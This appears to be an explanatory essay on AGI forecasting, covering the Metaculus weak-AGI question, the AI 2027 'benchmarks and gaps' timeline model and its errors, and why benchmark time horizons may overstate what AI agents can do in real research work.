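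Looser definitions of AGI give earlier dates. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, AGI is already here. Forrester, a research and consulting company, counts software as AGI if it pursues goals by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. This definition includes learning, for which GPT-5 got zero, so the disagreement is as much about how well a system must do each thing as about how many things it must do.

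### Four criteria and an Atari game

A much older joint threshold has been collecting forecasts since January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a single system would be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat with a person and a program and try to tell which is which
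- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of May 2, 2027. The date was October 17, 2027 by late October 2025 and September 3, 2027 by mid-2026, with the question still open. It moved four months later over a year in which models improved greatly. Between late October 2025 and mid-2026, the date for the site's question about a stricter form of general AI moved earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030.

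People have also changed their minds about which criterion will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, picked the Turing test as the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. By early 2026, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick thought only the Atari game criterion was still unmet. This count relies on GPT-3 for the ambiguous sentences and GPT-4 for the SAT, but the question requires one system to meet all the criteria. The difference probably matters little, since newer models should manage both.

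The 1984 game may be the last threshold met partly because companies gain little from training a language model to play it. Even if a model could already do it, someone would have to run the test under the question's rules. The date therefore depends on people's interest as well as models' ability, which may be why better models haven't brought it closer.

### When forecasters add the gaps

Some joint thresholds must be met in sequence, so the waiting times add up. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built a model of this kind, "benchmarks and gaps", for *AI 2027*. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task its company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

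The model starts from the date when AI systems saturate RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic define as a score of 1.5 on five of the seven tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work at an AI company. The table gives the median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also took part.

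| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or precise instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

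Adding the gap estimates is right only if each one measures the extra wait after the previous milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone to include everything before it, so their estimates can be added. They estimate little over a month for interacting projects because they expect most of that skill to arrive with the earlier milestones. But companies work on speed, cost and large codebases at the same time, so a forecaster who considers each gap separately can easily forget to subtract the overlap. If the gaps closed entirely in parallel, the total wait would equal the largest gap, which is about 18 months for both Lifland and FutureSearch.

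The model samples the gaps with a positive correlation, so long gaps tend to occur together. This widens the spread of their sum without changing its mean, whereas correlation does change the mean of the latest of several dates. Individual gaps are also very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for working without feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months. The median is 6 months, but the distribution is so skewed toward long gaps that the mean is about 21. The sum of the medians therefore underestimates the total, and one long gap can account for most of it.

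Much of the published criticism is about how little data supports these figures. Lifland and Jurkovic had good data only for the gaps in task length and in cost and speed, and estimated the other gaps "much less rigorously". Those other gaps make up about two fifths of Lifland's total and two thirds of FutureSearch's. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Even the benchmark part relies on it. A fitted curve predicted that RE-Bench would saturate in 2026, but Lifland's simulation used an interval from September 2025 to January 2031.

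A mistake in the code also made the model overestimate how much AI speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In one example, progress at the halfway point ran at 3.06 times the normal pace when it should have run at 1.87 times. The mistake made the median date about nine months too early. Lifland had already moved the model's median from 2028 to 2030 in May 2025 after feedback from readers, and the AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of that year.

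### Can developers speed up the slowest part?

Forecasts that treat each threshold separately leave out how companies respond to a bottleneck. Suppose a company divides its effort equally among three skills, and at that rate they would reach their thresholds after 12, 12 and 36 months, so all three would be met after 36 months. If the company moves everyone to the third skill once the first two are finished, it triples the effort on the remaining 24 months of work. That work then takes 8 months, and all three thresholds are met after 20.

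This is a best case because it assumes that tripling the effort triples the speed. That is plausible for collecting better audio data, but much less so for a breakthrough that nobody yet knows how to make. Khoja and Hiscott point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publicly discussed memory or continual learning in August 2025. This shows that effort is going to the weakest domain, which is some reason to expect a breakthrough sooner than the two zeros alone would justify.

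However, companies don't always work on their systems' weakest skills. Khoja and Hiscott think audio skills lag because the largest companies give them low priority, and they cite a startup, Sesame AI, whose voice models were well ahead. Companies put effort where it has commercial value, so the argument that they will fix the weakest skills holds for weaknesses that customers notice but not for the Atari game.

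A single advance can also raise several scores, as reasoning training did for mathematics, science and coding. Better vision would probably raise GPT-5's scores in three or four of the ten domains at once, though it may not help with long-term memory. Khoja and Hiscott call general progress "a tide that lifts many boats" and expect it to help even with intuitive physics. The shared luck *Z* in the delay formula represents this effect, so a forecaster who uses a high correlation has already accounted for it and shouldn't shorten the delay again.

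### Requirements that no benchmark includes

A job usually has unwritten requirements beyond what a benchmark tests, so AI may pass the benchmark before it can do the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time.

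Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. The ratios are 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google when they use an estimate for the best model anywhere, but drop to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the models. Naam attributes the overstatement to a selection effect, since benchmark builders need tasks that a program can score and so pick clear-cut ones over the messier tasks found in real work.

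Naam's essay answers three objections, each of which has some merit. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point, because Naam converts index scores into horizons instead of using measured horizons. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the data. Claude Fable 5.2 did beat GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work, but Anthropic hasn't published figures like OpenAI's that could settle whether it is far ahead.

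The third objection is that some tasks at work are impossible as written, which mainly affects the 80% figures. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible at every length. A model then has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did in METR's tests, the impossible tasks shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of 5.5, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

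OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, together with an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. On METR's tasks, the best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, about 13 times as long. Impossible tasks can't explain most of that gap. Some of it may arise because METR measures task length by timing people new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who already knows the company's code.

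Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Success rates on longer tasks suggest otherwise. They rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which implies that the horizon doubled every 2.7 to 3.7 months, depending on the steepness of the curve. That is about METR's pace or faster. Both trends are uncertain, because researchers may have handed over different kinds of tasks in October than in March. Models may also be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

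The dates depend more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. If horizons at work double every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, a 13-fold gap adds a delay of 13 months, and even Naam's 133-fold gap adds only about two years. If they grow much more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay gets longer with each threshold.

Some requirements have nothing to do with the model. In an earlier post under the same main title, OpenAI expected overall research to speed up less than its separate measures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities and judge the results. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents, which found that companies produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code. When that bottleneck goes away depends on how many reviewers a company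 employs and when it is willing to let an AI system approve the work, so a forecaster can't find the date by extending a curve through model scores.
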